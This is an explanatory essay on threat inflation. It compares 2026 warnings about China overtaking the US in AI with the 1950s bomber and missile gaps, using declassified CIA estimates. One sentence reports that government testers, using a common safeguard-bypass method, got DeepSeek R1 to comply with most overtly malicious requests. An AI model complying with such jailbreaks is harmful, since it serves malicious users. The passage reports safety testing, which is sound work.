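# Threat inflation and "gap" narratives in warnings about rival AI progress

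## What threat inflation is and how a warning can feed a race

During 2026, American officials and AI companies warned repeatedly that China might overtake the United States in artificial intelligence. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures, including one in which Chinese firms catch up and authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI. Two days later, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast the United States as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain" (Quaggin, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, a policy he called pacing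 (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Opponents replied that China would then win. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that this reply misreads what Beijing can do. Its title refers to the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what counts as threat inflation. The term means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. Evidence about a rival is nearly always ambiguous, though, and a careful analyst may reasonably lean towards the gloomier reading, so the line between caution and inflation needs drawing with some care. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the US government argued for invading Iraq, proposed four signs, any one of which is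 enough:

- claims beyond anything that disinterested experts would find plausible
- a steady run of worst-case assertions on questions that have little to do with one another
- a stricter standard for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence
- circular reasoning

Officials reasoned in a circle, for instance, when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Of the four signs, the one about unrelated questions is the most useful to outsiders, who seldom see the intelligence. Honest mistakes on separate matters should overstate the threat in some cases and understate it in others.

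### The terms

A gap narrative is a public story that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in one decisive capability. Christopher Mouton's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (RAND, 2023) lists a hypersonic missile gap, a microelectronics gap, a cobalt gap and an "artificial intelligence gap". The title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which characters planning to survive a nuclear war underground start worrying that the Soviets have better mine shafts. A gap narrative can be true, and it becomes threat inflation only when the evidence doesn't support it.

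Strategic warning is notice to decision-makers, early enough to act on, that a rival may gain a dangerous capability. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists gave strategic warning when they urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. US intelligence agencies make such judgments most formally in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint document in which an agency that disagrees can record its dissent. They produced one on Iraq's weapons in October 2002.

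Estimates often include a worst case, the most a rival could do, which hurried readers mistake for a forecast. For example, analysts might add up every advanced chip in China and calculate how large a model the whole stock could train. The result is an upper limit, and it becomes a forecast only if there is reason to think that Beijing is pooling the chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race story, found no concerted government move to pool them.

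Politicisation means distorting an estimate, or using it selectively, to serve a policy or a political interest. It does not require anyone to lie. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed official who denied lying about Iraqi weapons, saying "it was just a matter of emphasis."

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. If China responded by building more missiles, American planners would have another reason to look for them, even if neither government ever intended to attack.

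Mirror imaging is the assumption that a rival resembles oneself. Assuming that China shares American aims tends to exaggerate the threat. According to Transformer, American policymakers, many of whom see artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent person) as the finish line, assume that China is racing toward it too, while China's main national AI strategy is about spreading applications through industry and does not mention AGI. Mirror imaging can also hide a threat when analysts assume that China's circumstances match America's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, for reasons that include industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy. An analyst who forgets those constraints might conclude that a Chinese lab working on cheap, efficient models has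 no large ambitions, when it may be short of chips. An accusation of mirror imaging does not settle a dispute by itself, since both sides of the 1976 dispute over Soviet intentions accused the other of it.

### Being wrong and inflating

Public argument about past warnings tends to confuse three separate failings. An estimate may prove wrong, it may go beyond the evidence available when it was written, or it may be sound but misreported by the people who use it. The second and third are threat inflation, but an error alone is not, even if it is large.

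The German atomic bomb is a clear example of a threat estimate that was reasonable but proved wrong. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments chief and his physicists judged that a bomb would take three to four years. The Americans did not know this. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article otherwise hostile to talk of races, says the American scientists were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942 on the little intelligence they had.

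Kaufmann's example of overreach is the analyst Kenneth Pollack, whose 2002 book persuaded many moderates and liberals that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred. Pollack portrayed Saddam as reckless, almost suicidal, based mainly on seven decisions made between 1974 and 1993. One was a 1976 confrontation with Syria, which Pollack considered a blunder made without weighing the risks. Kaufmann replies that the dispute was mainly about Syria's damming of the Euphrates, and that Iraq got its water back. He finds that none of the seven decisions strongly supports Pollack's portrayal. If he is right, anyone could have seen the overreach in 2002 from the public history alone.

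The misreporting came from officials. The October 2002 estimate judged that Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the administration went on describing him as a man who would run almost any risk to do so. (The same document was far weaker on what weapons Iraq possessed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of its major judgments overstated the intelligence or lacked support in it. One estimate can therefore overreach on one page and suffer misreporting on another.)

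Telling these failings apart requires dated records of what evidence the analysts had, what they wrote, and what officials then told the public. Counting the rival's weapons years later shows only whether the estimate was wrong.

### From warning to race

For an exaggerated warning to feed a race, analysts must first make an estimate from uncertain evidence, someone must turn the estimate into a public claim, the government must respond to the claim, and the rival must react to the response. The reaction then becomes new evidence, and the sequence can start over. Liu and Widder (2026) describe such a loop in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. US export controls led the chipmaker Nvidia to sell China a chip with reduced specifications, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, and American officials took the result as grounds for more controls.

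It is a plausible story, but every step in it can fail, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The direction of past errors can help show whether fear leads analysts to overestimate a rival when they turn evidence into estimates. Uncertainty alone should produce errors in both directions, so a long record with about as many overestimates as underestimates would count against that idea. Overestimates in nearly every case would support it, especially if dissenting agencies were more accurate but had their views rejected.

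The step from estimate to public claim is the easiest to check when both texts are available, because readers can compare them and see whether the hedges were dropped. Both texts are available for Iraq. AI companies usually publish the warning without the internal analysis, although Anthropic's paper included some hedging. The company put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such figures necessarily uncertain. A phrase like "biggest risk" contains no number to compare with an estimate. Incentives matter at this step too. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) recounts how American politicians of both parties have long sought to persuade through fear, using China as one of two main examples. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you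 can get it done."

Much of the popular argument is weak on whether the claim caused the response or the response would have come anyway. Transformer notes that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while two contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for increases and cited China. But ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that period, and a defence ministry with no rival might have wanted more money for AI after seeing it. Better evidence would be testimony from the people who made the decision, or a decision that changed soon after a particular warning and for no other visible reason. Sometimes the policy comes first and the warning helps to win support for it. By Kaufmann's account, President Bush and his senior officials were set on removing Hussein from early 2001, more than a year before their public campaign about the threat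 began. A response can also be a failure to act. Anthropic, which itself warns about China, expects that in a neck-and-neck race governments could become reluctant to pass safety measures for fear of falling behind.

The rival's reaction is the hardest part to establish, because the best evidence is in the rival's own files. The public evidence is mixed. Liu and Widder found that Chinese state media describe American chip controls as an attempt to strangle the country's industry that only forces Chinese firms to innovate on their own. Transformer reports, citing Sacks, who was there, that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is evidence from the Chinese side. However, Anthropic observes that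 China launched its large programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the export controls, so at least part of the Chinese effort cannot be a reaction to them. Anthropic also suspects that state media call the controls futile in order to influence American policy. That is possible, so a Xinhua editorial may not reflect Beijing's planning.

Even an accurate warning can set off a race, and what governments believe may matter more than what is true. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that even if AI never makes a disarming nuclear strike possible, the fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could prompt an attack to prevent it.

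### Counting models and counting bombers

With enough photographs of airfields, an intelligence agency can count a rival's bombers and largely settle the argument over how many it has. AI progress can't be counted this way. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which needs observable facilities and has a narrow range of uses. Civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspecting one intrudes on the other.

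Private companies do most AI development, and they do not release everything they build. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws. Anyone comparing the two countries by their publicly available products would have missed it. Bluffing is also easy. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fake an advance and lead its rivals to spend heavily on pursuing something unachievable.

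The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* spoke of a "six to nine month gap". Both may be true. Suppose the best American model answers 93 questions out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese model answers 90. The gap is about 3 percent, but if American models first reached 90 eight months earlier, it is also eight months, and a newspaper could accurately report either figure. Measured by chip production, the gap is growing, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese analysts seem to be aware of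 the problem. On a Lawfare podcast, the researcher Sam Bresnick, who had read dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI, said that Americans worry about China catching up while the Chinese worry that they are behind and may be falling further back.

None of these figures measures military advantage directly. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side deploys them faster.

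The commentator Jackie Singh goes too far in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) by claiming that outsiders have no means of measuring which side leads and that the figures in circulation come from companies that stand to gain by them. In some respects AI is much easier to inspect than a bomber fleet. Researchers publish papers describing their methods, and Chinese labs have released many models for anyone to download. Americans in 1955 could not get hold of a Soviet bomber to test, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test a version of DeepSeek's R1 for itself. When the testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. Testers with no stake in the race can do similar work on any downloadable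 model.

It is unclear how long this will last. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. Outsiders can still count chips, up to a point, but the count is a poor guide to a model's quality, because R1 was competitive with its American rivals while using a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed they needed.

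### The opposite error

Worrying about threat inflation can lead analysts to warn too late. An analyst who was blamed for a false alarm has a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence next time, and if a capability arrives quickly, the wait may use up the months in which someone could have acted. For example, Anthropic says that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself, and could have used it against American infrastructure. How close any Chinese lab was is disputed, but even a real chance of one getting there first would have made it dangerous to warn defenders too late for them to repair their software.

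A critic who shows that China is not catching up has answered the gap narrative but has not shown that the danger is small. The speaker in the Stanford FSI discussion pointed out that some capability thresholds are dangerous in themselves, and that a country six to nine months behind will still cross them six to nine months later.

Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation also apply to reassurance. Someone who takes the most comforting view of China's chip supply, its leaders' intentions and its army's skill with software is making best-case assertions about only loosely connected matters, and deserves the same suspicion as an official who takes the most alarming view of all three.

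## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954–1961

Between 1954 and 1961, many Americans twice came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, first in heavy bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Both alarms were false. The CIA has since declassified most of the estimates, so anyone can compare what observers saw with what analysts wrote and what generals and senators told the public.

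### The Moscow air display

Western intelligence could see little of the Soviet Union in those years, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and for most of the decade the West had no agents with access to the missile programmes. Military parades were therefore an important source of information. On 13 July 1955, Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted ten Bisons, a new four-engined jet bomber, flying overhead in formation, then nine, then nine more. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the factories had built about twice as many as were flying.

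According to a much-repeated story, the same aircraft circled back and flew past again. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, refers to "what appear to have been the same 10 aircraft" and adds that these were probably all the Bisons in existence. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers of two types making six passes. But Fred Kaplan, in a history of nuclear strategy that Bird and Bird excerpt, says that some analysts thought of this explanation only years later and that nobody has confirmed it.

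Kaplan's caution seems right. The versions disagree about the types of aircraft and the number of passes, and later counts don't settle the matter. In May 1957 the CIA thought that 35 to 45 Bisons were in service. A fleet of either 10 or 28 in July 1955 could have grown to that size in two years.

The aircraft seen overhead were only the starting point for estimates of bomber production. All the Bisons came from one factory, at Fili in Moscow. Analysts estimated its floor space partly from wartime German aerial photographs. They then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that it built bombers in batches of ten, and that its output would rise along the same learning curve as in American aircraft plants. They also assumed that a second factory would open once Fili reached peak output. None of these assumptions was absurd, but nobody had seen a second factory, and errors in one assumption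 compounded errors in the others.

Analysts also made assumptions about which targets Moscow wanted to be able to hit. American targeting studies suggested that it would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit them all. Kaplan reports that analysts treated evidence that fitted this aim as true, regardless of what other evidence suggested. This resembles the circular reasoning that Kaufmann found in the case for invading Iraq.

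The estimate partly supports Kaplan. In the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), the joint NIE of that March, the agencies explained that current evidence was incomplete, so they had also relied on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they required. They estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bear turboprop bombers, and called the evidence that Bears had reached operational units "tenuous". By mid-1959 they expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. They used the same figures for the worst case and the forecast, describing forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire", though they would not say with confidence that it would have them.

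| Estimate | Soviet heavy bombers projected |
|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 (jets only) by mid-1959 |
| March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| Later in 1956 | about 220 by mid-1957, about 800 by mid-1960 |
| 1957 | 400–600 in 1960 |
| 1958 | 100–200 in 1960 |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service with its long-range air force through the Cold War. So the 1954 forecast, made the year before Aviation Day, was much more accurate than later ones.

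### Who gained from a high number

Government directives at the time left military intelligence to the armed services and confined the CIA mostly to economic and scientific matters. The bomber figures therefore came from an office of the Air Force, which would receive more bombers if the figures were high. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lagging Research and Development*, for example, the argument for a 137-wing Air Force drew on the six new types of aircraft that the Soviet Union had shown in the previous year.

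Calls for more bombers predated the evidence for them. In 1948, a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk. In June 1955, a month before Aviation Day, Senator Stuart Symington was already warning that the Soviet Union might have passed the United States in making long-range jet bombers and might also be well ahead on the ICBM. His warning appears in a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Symington, a Missouri Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, had better material for this claim after Aviation Day.

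In April 1956 Symington opened Senate hearings on air power. *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 63 sessions and 100 witnesses. General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the American bombers, testified that Russia would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s. Democrats proposed an extra $1.16 billion for the Air Force, and Republicans offered $500 million, most of it for B-52s. Defence Secretary Charles Wilson said that if the money had been necessary, "I would have asked for it", according to a report from that June in Papers Past. By July the Air Force had its increase, and the argument was now about whether to spend it on B-52s.

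The two Republicans on Symington's five-man panel disagreed with its report. Saltonstall, in *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report*, called it unduly pessimistic and complained that it gave too little weight to the Defence Department's civilian leaders. He considered American forces, taken together, already superior to Soviet ones.

The extra money came soon after the warnings, and over the objections of the minister who would have to spend it. This is good evidence that the gap narrative caused the increase. It is weaker evidence that the narrative shaped the B-52 programme as a whole, because The Press (1956) reported that the administration had already decided to raise production to a peak of 20 a month before LeMay asked for more, though the same alarming estimates may have influenced that decision too.

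### How the bomber estimates came down

The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, crossed the Iron Curtain eight times between 20 June and 10 July 1956. Its photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the C&E Museum's official account, credits these photographs with ending the controversy and allowing the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s.

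The empty bases did not rule out bombers elsewhere, but there was also evidence from the factory. Edward Proctor ran a group of CIA economists who had come to the subject by studying Soviet military spending. They knew how to read serial numbers on manufactured goods, and attachés with long lenses had photographed the tail numbers of Bisons leaving the Fili factory. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, with none ending in 15 to 19. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which left no time for the factory to have built aircraft with the missing numbers. The batches were of five, so output was about half what the Air Force supposed.

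The Air Force answered that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew. The argument was reasonable, and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had no estimate ready to replace the old one. The bomber gap ended more slowly than the official account suggests. In May 1957, ten months after the flights, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put operational strength at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, compared with the roughly 90 and 130 projected in the last estimate. It cast doubt on the forecast of 800 by 1960 but recommended waiting for the annual estimate before changing it.

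That estimate still gave 400 to 600. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison the president's son wrote for the White House staff secretary, records that the Army and the Joint Staff thought these figures too high and that the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range. The estimate fell to 100 to 200 in 1958.

When the CIA began giving Congress lower Bison figures in November 1956, secrecy kept it from saying where they came from, which made it hard to convince Congress that the correction was right. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money, and no one who knew the answer could tell them.

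Gathering this intelligence also risked alarming other countries, even if the photographs might calm fears in Washington. President Eisenhower had stopped flights over the Soviet Union on 10 July 1956, and that autumn the CIA pleaded to photograph about 15 more areas. According to the agency's history of the U-2 (CIA, 1992), Eisenhower replied that world opinion would see the flights as "provocative and unjustified".

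### Sputnik and the 500 missiles

On 26 August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The National Security Archive's introduction to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David 2020) says that American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough up to then, including these two. The analysts who made the next estimates had just underestimated Soviet progress.

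Eisenhower called Sputnik "one small ball in the air" and lost popularity for it. In closed session, however, the CIA told senators that the Russians were far ahead in some important techniques and moving fast. After the session, Symington told reporters it was "a sad and shocking story" (Time, *Unpleasant Information*). Meanwhile, a panel of outside experts under the businessman H. Rowan Gaither had warned Eisenhower in a secret report that a surprise attack could destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. Symington campaigned to have the report published, and much of it soon reached the newspapers.

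In December 1957 the agencies issued a special estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (Stoertz, 1970), calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. Kaplan's theory is that once the 500 bombers failed to appear, Air Force Intelligence changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The two figures match, and so does the supposed list of Soviet targets behind them. But John Eisenhower's comparison shows that the swap was less direct than Kaplan suggests, because the 1957 estimate still contained 400 to 600 heavy bombers. The bomber forecast fell only in 1958, while the forecast of 500 missiles stayed.

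The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He was bluffing, but in June two of the CIA's missile analysts, Proctor and Roland Inlow, examined such statements and accepted that mass production had begun. The missile that had impressed the world, known in the West as the SS-6, was an excellent space rocket but a clumsy weapon, because it weighed about 500,000 pounds and ran on supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. American analysts later concluded that Moscow had decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a few and continue developing better designs.

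American radar and listening posts could detect most Soviet launches, but by August 1958 they had picked up only six ICBM tests. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, a former aide of Symington's who now worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, saw that this didn't fit the forecast that Moscow would have hundreds of ICBMs by 1961. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing or hiding tests, and Symington took him to see Dulles. An interagency committee searched for the missing tests, found none, and guessed that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles by mistake. Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction, but the error was in the forecast rather than the test count.

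In August 1959, a panel of engineers and officers that advised Dulles concluded that the Soviet missile programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests since the previous November but had learned of only 15. It still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

### The estimates beside the missiles

The table compares the main ICBM estimates with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The figures come from the CIA's review, John Eisenhower's memorandum, and the essay by CIA officers Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in the collection by Bird and Bird. The 1957 and 1958 estimates are for missiles. From February 1960 the agencies mostly counted launchers, because a missile could not be fired without one.

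| Estimate and agency | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957, joint | 500 (earliest) | 500 (latest) | – | – |
| 1958, joint | – | – | 500 during 1962, perhaps 1961 | – |
| February 1960, joint | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 35 | about 200 | – | 700 |
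| August 1960, Army and Navy | a few | about 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, joint | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, State Department | – | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| **Launchers actually deployed** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

According to Parkinson and Potter, the Army and Navy took the low end of the joint range in February 1960. Kaplan gives even lower Army and Navy figures for that month (50, 125 and 200 missiles for the last three columns), which look very similar to the ones the two services put forward in August.

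Almost every number is too high, which fits the idea that fear pushed the estimates up. But the estimates were not independent. Each began from the last, and Stoertz says the estimators meant to adjust gradually, so the errors are closer to one large mistake made repeatedly than to a dozen separate ones. The joint range of February 1960 even reused an assumption from the bomber gap, with one missile factory at the low end and two at the high end.

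The Army and Navy estimates were the closest, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously. One reason was that low estimates suited the two services' budgets. If the Soviet Union had few missiles, the Air Force lost its best argument for building thousands of its own, and more money would be left for the other services. Another was that the Navy's intelligence chief had refused to believe in the first Soviet atomic bomb for years after it exploded. Because an agency that always guesses low will be right whenever the true number is low, the Army and Navy's success in 1961 shows only that the government should have looked harder at why they disagreed, not that they reasoned better.

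Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note in February 1961 saying that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". The analysts could have declined to give numbers for a less important weapon, but planners needed something to plan against. Kent's hedges were honest, but a range in a budget document has the same effect whether or not its authors believe it.

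### Looking for something that was not there

Failing to find missile bases in a country the size of the Soviet Union proves very little until someone has searched nearly all of it. In the spring of 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible. It could not judge twelve, and it considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

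Inlow calculated from American experience that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and could hardly stay invisible. The Air Force said instead that intelligence was missing the evidence. Some SAC officers even gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. They treated the absence of visible missiles as evidence of good hiding, so no observation could have counted against their claim.

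U-2 flights might have settled the missile gap question sooner, but Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly in hope of an arms agreement. He then let them resume under political pressure. On 1 May 1960 Soviet missiles shot down the plane of Francis Gary Powers, whose targets included the suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The flights over the Soviet Union ended, and the crisis wrecked a Paris summit where the leaders had hoped to make progress on a nuclear test ban.

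Satellites took over in August 1960, when the first successful flight of Corona, a secret programme that dropped capsules of film back to earth, covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were coarser, but a December mission photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the great Soviet ICBM force barely existed. He also said that the force would exist one day, because the whole economy was geared to such work.

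By September the photographs covered enough Soviet territory that the absence of launchers in them was evidence that few existed. The NIE of 21 September 1961 put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire on the United States and projected little increase in the months ahead, though the Air Force still dissented.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an adviser on nuclear war plans, later wrote that this estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about 40 American ones, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats his account. The estimate actually gave a range of 10 to 25, though Ellsberg was right about the number of missiles. Stoertz's review describes the September range as somewhat high and says that analysts lowered it afterwards. Their later study of the whole programme arrived at four launchers for the middle of 1961. The often-quoted ratio of ten to one is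 therefore a good description of the balance, but it does not come from the September estimate.

### What politicians did with the numbers

Long before that, the high figures had entered political debate. Symington and other Democrats heard the Air Force's version and did not know that the agencies disagreed. At the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank, analysts tested their conclusions by assuming that only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles took part in an attack. They considered these numbers low because the estimates they had read forecast 500. After the 1958 estimate, the highest of all, the CIA stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors, so RAND's analysts did not know that some agencies now expected only 50. In January 1959, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter published an influential article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which argued that whether American bombers could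 survive an attack mattered more than how many missiles each side had. This was a better argument than Symington's, but it depended on the same pessimistic estimates.

In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new Defence Secretary, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence analysts were now estimating what the Soviet Union meant to build rather than what it could build. His predecessor had spoken of a possible Soviet lead of three to one. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain the change of method. In a hearing that went badly for him, Dulles insisted that the lower figures reflected new evidence. The new method was an improvement because it separated a worst-case estimate from a forecast, but to a suspicious senator it looked like politicisation by the White House.

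In 1958 Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster traced it to the imaginary second factory and the other production assumptions, and the president took the missile gap less seriously from then on. But he could not explain his doubts. When Symington told him in August 1958 that the CIA was misleading him, Eisenhower replied only that the senator's sources could not know everything. He never mentioned the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he called the bomber gap "always a fiction" and said the missile gap looked like another fiction.

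John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, had grounds for predicting a Soviet lead in ICBMs, because the government's own analysts expected one. On the eve of the election, their joint estimate for mid-1961 was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers, while an American schedule from 1957 had provided for 65 Atlas missiles by that year. Eisenhower rightly doubted the gap, but he couldn't be certain, because his photographs didn't cover the whole Soviet Union.

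Kennedy exaggerated in suggesting that a Soviet lead in one weapon, even a real one, would leave the country at Moscow's mercy. The United States had well over a thousand bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, many more than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. The first conclusion of the February 1960 estimate, as released by the CIA (1960), was that Soviet rulers probably thought their forces could not prevent "the nuclear devastation of the USSR". Stoertz argues that the estimates contributed to the missile gap but did not cause it, since part of the scare came from people publicly comparing projected Soviet forces with planned American ones. Well-publicised launch failures also made the American programme look worse than it was.

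According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, Kennedy's new Defence Secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had firmly believed in the gap, but when they went through the Corona photographs themselves in January 1961, they could find no launchers. On 6 February McNamara told reporters, in what he thought was a background briefing, that there was no missile gap. The headlines embarrassed the White House, and Kennedy said that the studies were not finished. His answer was evasive but accurate, since Kent's gloomy note about the evidence dates from the following week, and in June the agencies still projected 50 to 100 launchers for that summer.

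The public first learned of the September estimate's finding through a leak. Four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done a great deal to spread the missile gap claim, wrote that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. Khrushchev was then pressing the West to leave Berlin, and the administration decided to tell Moscow openly that it knew how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had. On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit by striking first. The speech meant that Khrushchev could no longer use the supposed gap, which had been useful to him too for four years.

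### Which programmes the gaps enlarged

The United States would have had long-range missiles even without fears of a missile gap. Eisenhower made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955, and in 1956 the Navy began work on the submarine missile that became Polaris, both before Sputnik. Fear of Soviet progress also lay behind those decisions, but that fear was justified because the Soviet Union did have a missile programme and flew an ICBM first. This weakens the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' claim that the mistaken American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs. The sprint probably hastened the build-up of a large American missile force rather than the development of the ICBM itself.

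The clearest effects were on pace and quantity. After Sputnik, according to Bird and Bird, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. It also put money into science teaching and student aid. The Air Force acted on the warnings selectively. It spread its bombers over more bases and kept some in the air, which also helped the case for more bombers. It resisted the proposal to put them in hardened underground shelters, citing a cost of perhaps $10 billion. Kaplan thinks the real objection was that shelters would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne alert.

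Minuteman is the strongest example of a programme that continued after the false estimate that inspired it was corrected. The solid-fuelled missile could be kept in an underground silo for years and launched within minutes. On 28 March 1961, seven weeks after McNamara's remark, Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up Polaris and double Minuteman production capacity. The first Minuteman missiles entered service in October 1962, a year after Gilpatric's speech, and by 1967 there were 1,000.

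The United States had sound military reasons to continue the missile buildup. Atlas and the early Titan were slow to fuel and easy to destroy. Putting missiles in silos addressed Wohlstetter's concern about vulnerability, which applied whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead. A force that could survive an attack also gave a president less reason to fire early. But these reasons don't explain why the United States needed 1,000 missiles.

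McNamara explained the buildup in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but could build many, so the United States insured itself by building first. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. President Johnson had told an audience in Tennessee that March, off the record, that satellites had shown that the old guesses were far off and that the country had built things it didn't need.

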